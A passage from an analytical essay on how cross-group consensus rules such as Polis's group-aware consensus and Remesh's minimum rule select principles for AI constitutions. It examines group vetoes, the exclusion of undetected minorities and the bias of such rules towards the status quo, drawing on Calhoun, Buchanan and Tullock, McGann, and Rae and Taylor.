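# Minority Veto and Minority Exclusion in Cross-Group Consensus Rules for AI Principles

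## How a cross-group consensus rule chooses principles for an AI

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers use to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Each principle is usually one sentence, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. To train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, they had a model do the labelling, guided by a list of principles and a few examples.

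Training has two stages. In the first, the developers give the model prompts that tend to draw out harmful answers, then ask it to criticise its answer using a principle and rewrite it. They repeat this several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tune a model (continue its training) on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The principles thus influence the assistant through many small comparisons, and an idea left off the list of principles plays no part in them.

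Bai and colleagues chose their list of roughly ten principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 American adults for principles and trained a model on the result. Their reasons were that people differ over what counts as harm, and that earlier research had found language models expressing the values of a limited part of society. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also argues that no single person or institution should decide for everybody how an AI should ideally behave. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and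 OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. Elsewhere OpenAI describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

Public votes on AI principles are still uncommon. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts on the constitution it published in January 2026. This long document explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, and it replaced an earlier list of standalone principles. A list suits voting better because participants can judge one sentence at a time.

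A developer who has collected a few hundred statements from the public, some of them in direct conflict, can use a cross-group consensus rule to choose among them. The organisers first divide the participants into groups, then score each statement by its support in every group. Researchers often call the aim "bridging", which means finding statements that people accept even though they otherwise disagree. If the developer instead kept the statements with the most support overall, a like-minded 60% of participants could fill the list with principles that the other 40% reject.

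### From votes to groups: the Polis procedure

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Polis, an open-source web application from 2012. Participants in Taiwan's vTaiwan programme used it to deliberate on regulating Uber, and Huang and colleagues used a modified version for their experiment. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out the full procedure in *Polis*.

**Statements and votes.** The organisers describe a topic and usually enter some seed statements as examples. Participants see statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements, which moderators may remove if abusive or off topic. The order is partly random, but the software is more likely to show statements that are new, have drawn agreement, or help to tell participants apart. Two people who each cast thirty votes may therefore have judged quite different statements.

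The votes form a table, called the vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty because few people have the patience to vote on every statement. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation, so at most about one cell in seven held a vote.

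The next steps need a complete table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60% of the voters agreed, 30% disagreed and 10% passed, the average is +0.3, so everyone who did not vote on the statement gets +0.3. Polis excludes participants who cast fewer than seven votes. It uses the filled-in values only to place people on a map, and calculates the final scores from real votes.

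**Projection to two dimensions.** With 275 statements, each participant's votes form a row of 275 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 275-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the line along which these points are most spread out, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. A participant's positions along the two lines are their coordinates on a flat map. People with similar voting records land close together, but disagreements that have little to do with either line mostly don't show up on the map.

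The position of a participant with few votes on the map depends partly on how the method handles missing votes. The technique begins by subtracting each column's average, which turns every cell filled with an average into a zero and pulls these participants towards the centre. Polis corrects for this by multiplying a participant's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number the participant voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can overshoot early on, and they reported a bug that weakened it in conversations with heavy moderation.

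**Clustering.** The software then divides the map into opinion groups with k-means. This algorithm starts from $K$ provisional centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to save computation, and then merges them into two to five groups with a second round of k-means. It chooses the number of groups by the silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants lie close to their own group and far from the others. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row.

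The groups depend on the method used to find them. *Opinion Groups*, from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledges that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but acknowledges that newer techniques can find patterns that k-means cannot.

### Scoring a statement

For each group $g$ and statement $s$, let $a_{g,s}$ be the number of members who agreed with the statement and $n_{g,s}$ the number who voted on it at all. Polis estimates the group's agreement rate as

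$$p_{g,s} = \frac{a_{g,s} + 1}{n_{g,s} + 2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 are pseudocounts, imaginary votes that keep a small number of real ones from producing an extreme estimate. A group in which nobody has voted gets 1/2, and one in which all three voters agreed gets 4/5 instead of the raw rate of 1. In a large group the pseudocounts have little effect. For example, 280 agreements out of 400 give 281/402, or 0.699, against a raw rate of 0.70. A pass counts as a vote in the denominator, so people who pass on a statement because they are unsure about it lower its agreement rate exactly as much as if they had disagreed.

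The score that Polis calls group-aware consensus is the product of these rates over all groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} p_{g,s}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1 and comes close to 1 only if nearly everyone in every group agrees. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* (another name for the same score) explains that the score is intended to let even one small group, if united against a statement, keep its score low when all the other groups support it unanimously. A statement with 70–80% support in every group will also tend to score higher than one that relies on support from a couple of large groups. The same page cautions that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

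Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, works with a simpler formula. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used it to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. A statement's score there is the agreement rate of its least favourable group:

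$$b(s) = \min_{g}\; p_{g,s}.$$

Here $p_{g,s}$ is again group $g$'s agreement rate, but Remesh uses a language model and a statistical model to predict how each participant would have voted on every statement they did not see, then calculates the rates from the completed table. Polis instead fills the gaps with averages and then scores only the real votes. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) puts the reported accuracy of Remesh's predictions at 75 to 80%. Konya and colleagues also defined the groups differently, fixing them in advance by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, although they note that one could apply the same formula to groups found by clustering.

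Revel and Pénigaud give a small example of the minimum rule. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The minimum rule ranks the second statement higher, by 0.30 to 0.10, and so does the product rule, by 0.105 to 0.08. But if the two parties are the same size, the first statement has 45% support overall and the second has 32.5%. Either rule can rank a less popular statement above a more popular one, and neither guarantees that the winner is popular in any group.

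The product and the minimum can also rank outcomes differently. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, gives an example with 60 approvals divided between groups of 70 and 30 voters. The minimum is highest when 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one approve, a rate of 60% in each. The product is then 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve instead, the rates are 43% in the large group and 100% in the small one, and the product rises to about 0.43. For a given number of supporters, the product favors equal numbers from each group, while the minimum favors equal shares of each group.

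Neither formula includes group size. A group of 30 and a group of 900 each contribute one agreement rate, with equal weight. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this about the minimum rule, and add that the group with the lowest agreement rate dominates it entirely.

### A public of 1,000

Choosing principles by score requires a pass mark. In this example, the clustering algorithm has divided 1,000 participants into group A, with 600 members, and group B, with 400. Everyone votes on every statement, the groups are large enough to ignore the pseudocounts, and a statement becomes a principle if its group-aware consensus reaches 0.72. This is close to the effective pass mark of 0.723 in the selection by Huang and colleagues, which also had two groups. Two statements are up for decision.

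| | Agreement in A (600) | Agreement in B (400) | Overall support | Product | Outcome at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 100% | 70% | 88% | 0.70 | Fails |
| Second statement | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Passes |

The first statement fails with 880 supporters, while the second becomes a principle with only 850. Under the minimum rule, the statements would score 0.70 and 0.85, so the same pass mark would give the same results.

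Group B blocked the first statement, and group A could not have prevented this because it was already unanimous. No agreement rate exceeds 1, so the product of the rates can't be higher than the lowest one. A group with less than 72% agreement therefore blocks the statement under either rule. This is the group veto, the power of one group to keep a statement below the pass mark however strongly the others support it. The product rule is stricter because reservations in several groups add up. A statement with 84% agreement in both groups scores 0.7056 and fails, although it would have passed if either group had been unanimous.

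A veto in group B takes 113 of its 400 members. If that many disagree or pass, agreement in B drops to 287 out of 400, or 0.7175, and the statement fails even if everyone in A agrees. If the 113 objectors are instead spread over the two groups in proportion to size, with 68 in A and 45 in B, agreement is about 89% in each group, the product is 0.79, and the statement passes comfortably. The same number of people object in both cases, and they differ only in how the algorithm grouped them, which depends on their votes on other statements.

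Minority exclusion occurs when a minority has no veto because the algorithm does not detect it as a separate group and the organisers do not name it as one. However united the minority is, its members count only as a fraction of the larger groups they fall into.

How serious this is depends on what "minority" means. A minority of opinion is a set of people who vote alike across many statements and differently from most other participants. This is the kind a clustering algorithm can find. A minority of identity or interest is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as a disability or a religion, or a stake in what the model does. They may vote alike on most statements or on hardly any. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 participants are blind, 30 in A and 20 in B, and that their opinions on AI otherwise vary as much as everyone else's. A statement asks the model to answer with pictures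 wherever it can. All 50 object and the other 950 agree. Agreement is 95% in both groups, the score is 0.9025, and the statement becomes a principle even though the blind participants, whom it affects most, all object.

On Polis, these 50 people would have a veto only if their votes on other statements happened to set them apart. On Remesh, the organisers could define them as a group if they had thought to ask who was blind. Such information can easily be missing. For example, the survey company that recruited Huang and colleagues' participants did not track race, so there is no count of how any racial minority voted on the principles that went into the model.

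## The case for giving every opinion group a veto

The designers of group-aware consensus wanted it to contain a group veto. The Computational Democracy Project presents the score as a remedy for the "tyranny of the majority", in which large blocs have their way. Small and colleagues, who include the developers of Polis, also want it to respect minority dissent. On this view, the rule worked properly when it rejected the statement with 880 supporters out of 1,000 because three in ten members of group B had not accepted it.

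The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, applies the same reasoning to AI in *Community Models*. It objects that simple majority rule lets 51% of a community overrule the other 49%, and it wants a constitution with broader support than the largest faction alone can give. Chorus Labs similarly explains in *Groups and consensus* that its platform weights groups equally, whatever their size, so that smaller groups are heard too.

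Taiwan's digital officials tried the idea on national policy. They praised Polis for keeping tiny groups visible, since even five people get their own circle on the map beside a group of tens of thousands. Audrey Tang, the country's former digital minister, explained that the government was accountable only for an agenda of statements that had convinced a supermajority in every cluster. Tang argued that 2,000 people who organised to vote identically would gain nothing, because they would still have to win over the significant minorities. On another occasion, Tang said that 5,000 such voters would appear as a single dot on the map. That description is slightly misleading, because Polis counts those voters individually when it calculates their group's agreement rate, although they can't raise the rate of a group they don't belong to.

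Supporters also hope that the veto changes what people propose, since anyone who wants a statement to score well has a reason to word it so that the other side can accept it. Small and colleagues report that 1,238 participants in vTaiwan's conversation about Uber divided into one group that favoured the company and one that opposed it. The opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. This shows that common ground existed, but not how much the scoring helped to produce it, because there was no similar conversation under majority voting for comparison. The evidence also comes from a single conversation, described by the platform's makers.

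Collective Constitutional AI requires a majority, but even a very large one may not be enough, as the statement with 88% support shows. With a pass mark of 0.72, every group must agree at a rate of at least 72%, so overall support must also be at least 72%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the method as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants choose would govern.

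### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century politician from South Carolina, made much the same case about government. His theory grew out of a dispute over tariffs on imports. The South exported staple crops, gained little from tariffs and paid more for manufactured goods because of them. Liberty Matters (2021), an online discussion series, traces the theory to the tariff of 1824, which united several interests into a majority although they had nothing in common except the hope of gain. James Madison had expected the size and variety of the republic to guard against such coalitions, but in this case they did not.

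Calhoun argues in *Union and Liberty*, which includes his *Disquisition on Government*, that elections make officials answer to the voters, but that this only gives power to whichever interests can assemble a majority. A majority is as tempted to abuse power as a king is, and it can do so through laws that look fair. For example, everyone may pay the same tax while one part of the country receives most of the spending. Written limits on power don't solve the problem, because the majority will control how officials interpret them.

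Calhoun concluded that government should consult each major interest separately, through its own majority, and give each a "negative", or veto, over the others. He called a majority of the whole population the numerical majority and the agreement of all the separate interests the concurrent majority. A cross-group consensus rule with a pass mark has the same structure, although a pass mark of 0.72 requires considerably more than a bare majority within each group.

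Giving every group a veto could cause deadlock. Calhoun thought this danger would push every interest to compromise, since a government that cannot act leads to anarchy. Liberty Matters quotes his claim that when action requires everyone's consent, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise". Little of this pressure exists when a developer selects principles for an AI, because a failed statement only makes the list one sentence shorter. Participants on Polis also don't negotiate with each other, so compromise depends on somebody writing a better statement before voting ends.

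Calhoun's own use of the theory also shows how much depends on who counts as an interest. *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, from the Bill of Rights Institute, explains that he consistently used it to defend the slaveholding states, which were a minority in the Union. The people enslaved there had no vote and therefore no veto. A veto can protect a minority from the majority while also protecting that minority's power over people who have no say.

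### Buchanan and Tullock on the cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock reached a related conclusion through a different argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person who must choose a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. This person expects two kinds of cost.

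External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on them. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, because anyone who expects a loss can refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and they rise very steeply near unanimity, where each voter can hold out for a better deal. Let $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ be the person's expected external and decision costs when $k$ people must agree. The best rule is the $k$ that minimises

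$$C(k) + D(k).$$

Nothing in this calculation favours a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock remark that 51% of voters seems hardly preferable to 49%. The best $k$ depends on what is at stake. For many ordinary public services, a fairly low requirement may do. But if a decision could take away people's rights or property, external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, and a rational person will want a rule close to unanimity. They give the example of zoning, where a city may need the consent of almost all the neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they add that majority voting by its nature forces the minority to accept losses it can't prevent or claim compensation for.

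A supporter of group vetoes can apply this argument to AI, where some principles could seriously harm the people who object to them, for instance by telling a model to ignore their religion or to withhold information they rely on. A strict rule also has smaller drawbacks here than in a legislature, because participants vote separately and cannot sell their consent, so there is little haggling. The main drawback is that one group can block popular statements.

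The argument does not apply directly to groups, however, because Buchanan and Tullock were writing about individuals. The economist Donald Boudreaux stresses this difference between them and Calhoun in Cafe Hayek's *Was Buchanan’s and Tullock’s Enterprise “Like” Calhoun’s?* (2017). Calhoun treated interests such as planters and merchants as the natural parts of society and gave the veto to them. For Buchanan and Tullock, groups form when individuals find them worthwhile, and have no right to a veto of their own. They also reserved unanimity for the choice of constitutional rules, and expected people to agree unanimously that most later laws could pass with less than unanimous support. An AI constitution fits neither category neatly, because it governs a very large number of later answers, as a constitutional rule would, but consists of particular instructions about behaviour.

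If every individual had to consent, any one of the 50 blind participants in the earlier example could stop the statement about pictures, but all 50 together cannot stop it if only groups A and B have to consent. Buchanan and Tullock's argument supports a group veto only if, as Calhoun openly assumed, the members of an interest are all affected in the same way and can therefore trust their majority to speak for them. A group that an algorithm has built from voting records may not meet that condition.

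Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society with a sharp and lasting division between classes, races or religions, in which one side starts with a clear advantage. People there know roughly which side they will be on, so they don't choose rules impartially. The political scientist Arend Lijphart later recommended a mutual veto for such societies, and bridging methods also try to deal with lasting divisions. Calhoun's argument suits both cases better because it takes opposed groups as given.

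### How few people can block a statement

How few people it takes to use a group's veto depends on the group's size. Keep the pass mark at 0.72, leave out the pseudocounts for now, and suppose that everyone outside one group agrees. A group with $n$ members then blocks the statement as soon as more than 28% of them disagree or pass. For any pass mark $t$, the number of objectors it takes is

$$k(n) = \lfloor (1-t)\,n \rfloor + 1,$$

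where the half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The last row of the table assumes that the algorithm has picked out 50 of the 1,000 participants as a separate group.

| Group size | Objectors needed | Share of the whole public | Blocking weight per person (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (group A) | 169 | 16.9% | 1.0 |
| 400 (group B) | 113 | 11.3% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 15 | 1.5% | 11.3 |

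Blocking weight here means the share of a successful block that each objector supplies, $1/k(n)$. Since $k(n)$ is close to $(1-t)n$, the weight per person is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-t)\,n}.$$

If one group is half the size of another, each of its members has about twice the blocking weight, because nearly the same proportion of a smaller group must object to block.

Smaller groups also have more influence per person when nobody has blocked anything. One more objector lowers their group's agreement rate by $1/n$, and lowers the product by $1/n$ times the other groups' rates. If A and B both agree at 85%, one more objector in A lowers the score by about 0.0014, and one in B by about 0.0021.

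The numbers in the table are the most objectors a block can require under the product rule. Fewer are needed when people in the other group also have reservations. If only 90% of A agrees, 80% of B has to agree, so 81 objectors in B are enough to block instead of 113. Under the minimum rule, a block by B would still take 113.

Pseudocounts make very small groups stronger still. Suppose that five people form a group and all of them vote on a statement. If all five agree, their estimated agreement rate is

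$$\frac{5+1}{5+2} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

If all five disagree, the rate is 1/7, or about 0.14, and unanimous support from the other 995 participants cannot raise the score. If four agree and one disagrees, the rate is 5/7, or about 0.714, just below the pass mark, so one person can block a statement that the other 999 participants support.

A group of five also holds a statement back slightly, even when all five are in favour. Their rate is 6/7, so the other groups' rates must multiply to at least 0.84 instead of 0.72. If a group has only one voter, its rate can't exceed 2/3, so no statement could pass. Pseudocounts therefore create an extreme veto of their own if a developer combines them with a fixed pass mark and tiny groups.

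This can affect larger groups too if few of their members voted on the statement. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, participants cast at most about one in seven of the possible votes. At that rate, a group of 50 would cast around seven votes on a typical statement. Two objections would give an agreement rate of 6/9, or 0.67, and block the statement. Whether the group used its veto would then depend heavily on which members happened to see the statement.

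### Why supporters want this for a shared AI

Supporters consider the extra weight of small groups an acceptable drawback when people have to live with a system they did not choose. The Collective Intelligence Project reached a narrower version of this view after trying community-written models. It found collective rules less useful for personal chatbots, because users can often get what they want by rewording a request. It sees a stronger case for them when a school district gives thousands of pupils an AI tutor, a hospital uses AI to decide who needs treatment first, or a court manages its caseload with legal AI tools. A pupil or patient who dislikes the rules of such a system cannot get around them by rewording a request, so being outvoted affects them more.

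Huang and colleagues offer a second reason, which they take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that people working on AI alignment should look for principles that are widely regarded as fair, instead of trying to program the one true moral theory into a machine. A fair procedure gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its results even where they disagree with them. Huang and colleagues suggest that their process could be a step towards this, because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote.

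But equal votes do not give people equal power to block. In the table, a member of the group of 50 has about eleven times the blocking weight of a member of A. Supporters can reply that a lasting minority with equal votes and no veto could lose every time, which is also unfair. This is a good reason to give extra weight to people who would otherwise keep losing, but a much weaker one for giving it to people who are merely in the smaller cluster.

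A veto also has more effect in an AI constitution than it had in Taiwan. Tang insisted on a supermajority within even a very small group, but added that the exercise was "not about deciding something", since the ministries remained responsible for carrying out people's suggestions. A veto there kept a proposal off an agenda. If a developer copies the statements that pass straight into a constitution, with no ministry involved, a veto keeps a proposal out of the rules themselves.

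Supporters concede that all of this depends on how the groups are drawn. The Computational Democracy Project calls for careful thought about clustering algorithms and suggests comparing their trade-offs by their effect on the score. The effect can be large. Blocking a statement that everyone else supports takes 113 objectors in B, which has 400 members. If an algorithm split B into two groups of 200, 57 objectors in either group would be enough, even with no change in votes.

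Calhoun similarly doubted that any government could give every interest a voice, but thought that consulting "a few great and prominent interests" would achieve most of the benefit. He reasoned that so many people would have to consent that those left out would be too few to be worth exploiting, and the gains would be split among too many. This argument is sensible for taxes, but it applies poorly to the 50 blind participants, since the other 950 voted for pictures because they like them, not to gain anything at the blind participants' expense.

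## The objection that a veto blocks harm but cannot secure protection

An AI model's rules can fail a minority by including a principle that harms it or by lacking one that it needs. A group veto helps only with the first problem, because it lets a group keep a statement out but not put one in. The largest group also has a veto, and can use it to block a statement that a minority depends on.

Suppose that the same public of 1,000 has 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, the pass mark is 0.72, and most participants from minority religions are in B. Someone proposes that the AI should not assume users are Christian when it answers questions about holidays and customs. In B 98% agree, and in A 60% agree, for a total of 752 supporters, or 75% of the public. The statement's group-aware consensus is 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588, so it fails. It also fails under the minimum rule, with a score of 0.60.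 It would pass under Calhoun's concurrent majority, since most people in each group support it.

The table shows how many people B needs for each purpose.

| Rule | To keep a statement out | To get a statement in |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the 1,000 | All 400 in B and 100 in A | All 400 in B and 101 in A |
| Group-aware consensus at 0.72 | 113 in B | All 400 in B and 432 in A |

Under majority rule, getting a statement in is about as hard for B as keeping one out. Under the cross-group rule, B can keep a statement out without any help, but to get one in it needs more than four times as many allies in A as it would under majority rule.

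Supporters of the veto can reply that B should look for wording that more of A will accept. A statement that the AI should respect all religions would probably pass, but it would give the model less guidance about the particular habit B wanted to change.

### What governs the model when a statement fails

When a statement fails, as some did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, people will still ask the model about its subject. The model's answers will then depend on the developer's other rules, training on human judgements of helpfulness, and patterns in the training text. If most of that text treats Christmas as the normal December holiday, the model will probably do the same.

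B can also block the opposite statement, that the AI should treat Christian customs as the norm. But if both statements fail, the model may still largely treat Christian customs as the norm. Each group has then used its veto once, but only A is content with the result. There is little reason to expect a neutral default, given the narrow range of values that earlier research had found in language models.

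The value of B's veto therefore depends on how well B fares under the default. If the developer's other rules already protect B well, B loses little when a protective statement fails. Otherwise, the veto benefits whoever chose the training text and wrote those rules.

*The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (McGann, 2004) describes a similar problem in legislatures, arguing that rules requiring more than a majority favor the status quo and the people who like or can tolerate it. These rules also give officials and courts more freedom to interpret the law, because legislators find it harder to correct them. Even the status quo is uncertain, since the same law can have different effects once technology changes. This problem is worse for AI, because developers often replace their models. Participants who blocked a statement because they were happy with the current model have no assurance that they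 will be happy with the next one.

McGann notes that US senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority of them hold up a bill, to obstruct civil rights legislation. Each time they succeeded, the existing treatment of Black Americans continued. In Northern Ireland in 2015, a veto called the petition of concern similarly blocked same-sex marriage despite a majority vote for it. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt distinguish the rights of minorities from their interests, and suggest that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of minorities in the legislature, but arguably not their rights.

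Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus. They suggest replacing the minimum rule for these questions with another measure, such as a count of approvals across the whole public. Alternatively, organisers could use bridging scores during the discussion to show participants where they agree, then select the final principles by approval.

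They also have evidence that consensus is possible on divisive subjects. They chose vaccine information as a hard test, and the resulting policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Some clauses in their policies had less support. A clause in the medical advice policy, which told the assistant to direct users to emergency services and then give approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR, had 65% support.

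Overall support is the size-weighted average of the groups' agreement rates, so however the participants are divided, at least one group's rate must have been 65% or below. The clause would therefore have failed a pass mark of 0.72 under either rule. Konya and colleagues kept it because they used the minimum rule to find ideas for the first draft and did not apply such a pass mark to the final clauses.

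### Unsure voters can block a statement too

Because Polis counts passes as votes, people can block a statement without disagreeing with it. Suppose that 95% of A agrees with a statement and 5% disagrees. In B, 70% agrees, 28% passes and 2% disagrees. Across the whole public, 850 people agree, 112 pass and only 38 disagree. The score is

$$0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665,$$

and the statement fails. If Polis left passes out of the calculation, B's agreement rate would be 280 out of 288, or about 97%, and the score would be 0.92.

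This could particularly affect statements that matter to few people. Someone who has never used a screen reader may not know whether an AI should format its answers for one, and may sensibly pass. If enough people in one group pass, blind users are left with the default, even though hardly anyone opposes the change.

One reasonable argument for counting passes is that, without them, a few confident voters could speak for a group that is mostly unsure. If 20 members of B agreed, 2 disagreed and 378 passed, excluding passes would give B an agreement rate of 91%, even though only 20 of its 400 members agreed. A developer might also hesitate to train a model on a sentence that a quarter of a group found unclear. One compromise would be to leave passes out of the agreement rate but require a minimum share of each group to agree. Twenty people would then not be enough to secure B's approval, and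 the statement with 850 supporters could still become a principle.

### Rae and Taylor on disappointed voters

The formal case for majority rule treats blocking and securing as equally important. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed that majority rule minimises a person's chance of voting for something that fails or against something that passes, if that person has no reason to expect to be on one side more often than the other.

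For example, suppose three voters are each equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of one another. Under majority rule, a voter is disappointed only if both of the others vote the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, someone who votes no always gets their way, but someone who votes yes is disappointed three times out of four. Since the two votes are equally likely, the overall chance of disappointment under unanimity is 3/8, compared with 1/4 under majority rule. With any number of voters, majority rule disappoints the smaller side.

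A defender of the veto can answer that an unwanted principle is worse than a missing one. Let $S$ be the share of people who want a principle, and suppose that everyone else objects to it. Let $w$ be how many times worse it is to impose the principle on an objector than to deny it to a supporter. Adopting the principle then does less harm than rejecting it if

$$S > w(1-S), \quad \text{or} \quad S > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

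If the two harms are equal, $w$ is 1 and the pass mark should be one half. Requiring 72% overall support makes sense if $w$ is about 2.6. The statement about holidays had 752 supporters, so even if the other 248 people all objected, rejecting it would be right only if each objector stood to lose about three times as much as each supporter.

McGann reports that Rae criticised Buchanan and Tullock for assuming, in their case for near-unanimity, that unwanted policies harm people far more than the lack of policies they want. This is plausible for a principle telling a model to withhold information that people rely on, but much less so for the statement about holidays, which would burden members of A very little. A single pass mark applies the same value of $w$ to both statements.

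But Rae and Taylor's result does not settle the matter for a lasting minority, because it concerns someone who could be on either side of each vote. Majority rule can disappoint fewer people than the alternative in every vote while disappointing the same 400 people each time.

### McGann on changing coalitions

McGann argues that majority rule protects even the worst-off minority better than other rules, because it gives that minority the best chance of overturning a bad result. Consider eight legislators, three of whom want policy $a$, three policy $b$ and two policy $c$. If changing the law takes five votes, the two who want $c$ can form a majority with either larger group, so both groups have a reason to offer them something. If it takes six votes, the two larger groups can change the law together, but neither can do so with only the smallest group's support. The smallest group therefore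 has no bargaining power under the six-vote rule, even though that rule was supposed to restrain the majority.

The general argument considers the worst result that a given person could be stuck with. Let $q$ be the number of votes needed to change a decision, and let $m_i(q)$ be the value to person $i$ of the worst outcome that no coalition including $i$ could overturn. Then

$$m_i(q) \ge m_i(q+1).$$

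Raising the requirement by one vote cannot give any new coalition the power to change the decision, but it can take that power away from existing ones. The set of outcomes that $i$ cannot escape therefore stays the same or grows, and the worst of them stays the same or gets worse. Majority rule gives everyone the best guarantee because it has the lowest requirement that still avoids contradictory decisions.

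A party left out of government can break up the ruling coalition by offering some of its members better terms. It can also concede issues it cares little about in exchange for support on one that is vital to it. McGann therefore considers unstable majorities useful, because no group has to lose permanently and ruling parties have a reason to include others. He cites the Netherlands and Sweden as countries where legislatures work largely by majority rule and parties still share power.

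Most of this does not carry over to a single vote on AI principles. Participants on Polis don't bargain with each other, and they can't reopen the result after voting ends. If everyone in A voted the same way, majority rule would let A decide everything, and B could not split A. A named or detected group also has a stronger position than the two legislators who wanted $c$, because its veto doesn't depend on how many votes it has.

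Majority rule can still help a minority that has allies. B needs only 101 supporters from A to pass a statement, and they can be different people each time. In the holidays example it had 360, so it would have won without bargaining. The choice between the rules depends partly on how A votes. A veto is B's only defence if A's members vote as a bloc, but it will mostly hinder B if they often disagree with each other, because B then has a fair chance of finding enough allies.

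McGann's criticism of the status quo applies more directly because it doesn't depend on bargaining. A developer could restore some of the protection McGann describes by repeating the vote periodically, so that people who lost could propose new wording and look for other allies.

### Softening the minimum rule

Konya and colleagues tried to reduce the power of the least favourable group, which dominates the minimum rule. They proposed a weighted average in which groups with lower agreement count for more, but need not count for everything. Let $p_{g,s}$ be group $g$'s agreement rate on statement $s$, as before, $b(s)$ the lowest of these rates, and $z_g$ the group's share of the public. The score is

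$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_g e^{\alpha\,(b(s)-p_{g,s})}\, z_g^{\beta}\, p_{g,s}}{\sum_g e^{\alpha\,(b(s)-p_{g,s})}\, z_g^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight reluctant groups get. When $\alpha$ is 0 they get none, and as it grows the score approaches the agreement rate of the least favourable group. The parameter $\beta$ controls how much group size matters. Groups count equally when $\beta$ is 0, by the square root of their size when it is 1/2, and in proportion to their size when it is 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 1 gives ordinary overall support.

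The next table applies the formula to the statement about holidays and to a second statement that reverses the groups' positions, with 98% of A and 60% of B in support.

| Settings | Statement B wants (A 60%, B 98%) | Statement A wants (A 98%, B 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ (overall support) | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.690 | 0.757 |
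| $\alpha \to \infty$, $\beta = 0$ (minimum rule) | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With $\alpha$ at 2 and groups counting equally, both statements just pass a mark of 0.72. B gains the principle it wanted but can no longer block one that 40% of its members do not support. If the formula also weights groups by size, A's statement passes and B's fails. Softening the rule therefore makes protection easier to secure and harm harder to block, because the formula uses only votes and does not distinguish protective statements from others. The right settings depend on whether failing to secure protection or failing to block harm matters more, and Konya and colleagues regard the choice of measure as an open question.

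### Evidence from Community Notes

The social network X has used a cross-group rule on a much larger scale. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until February 2022 a note instead needed about 84% of its raters to call it helpful.

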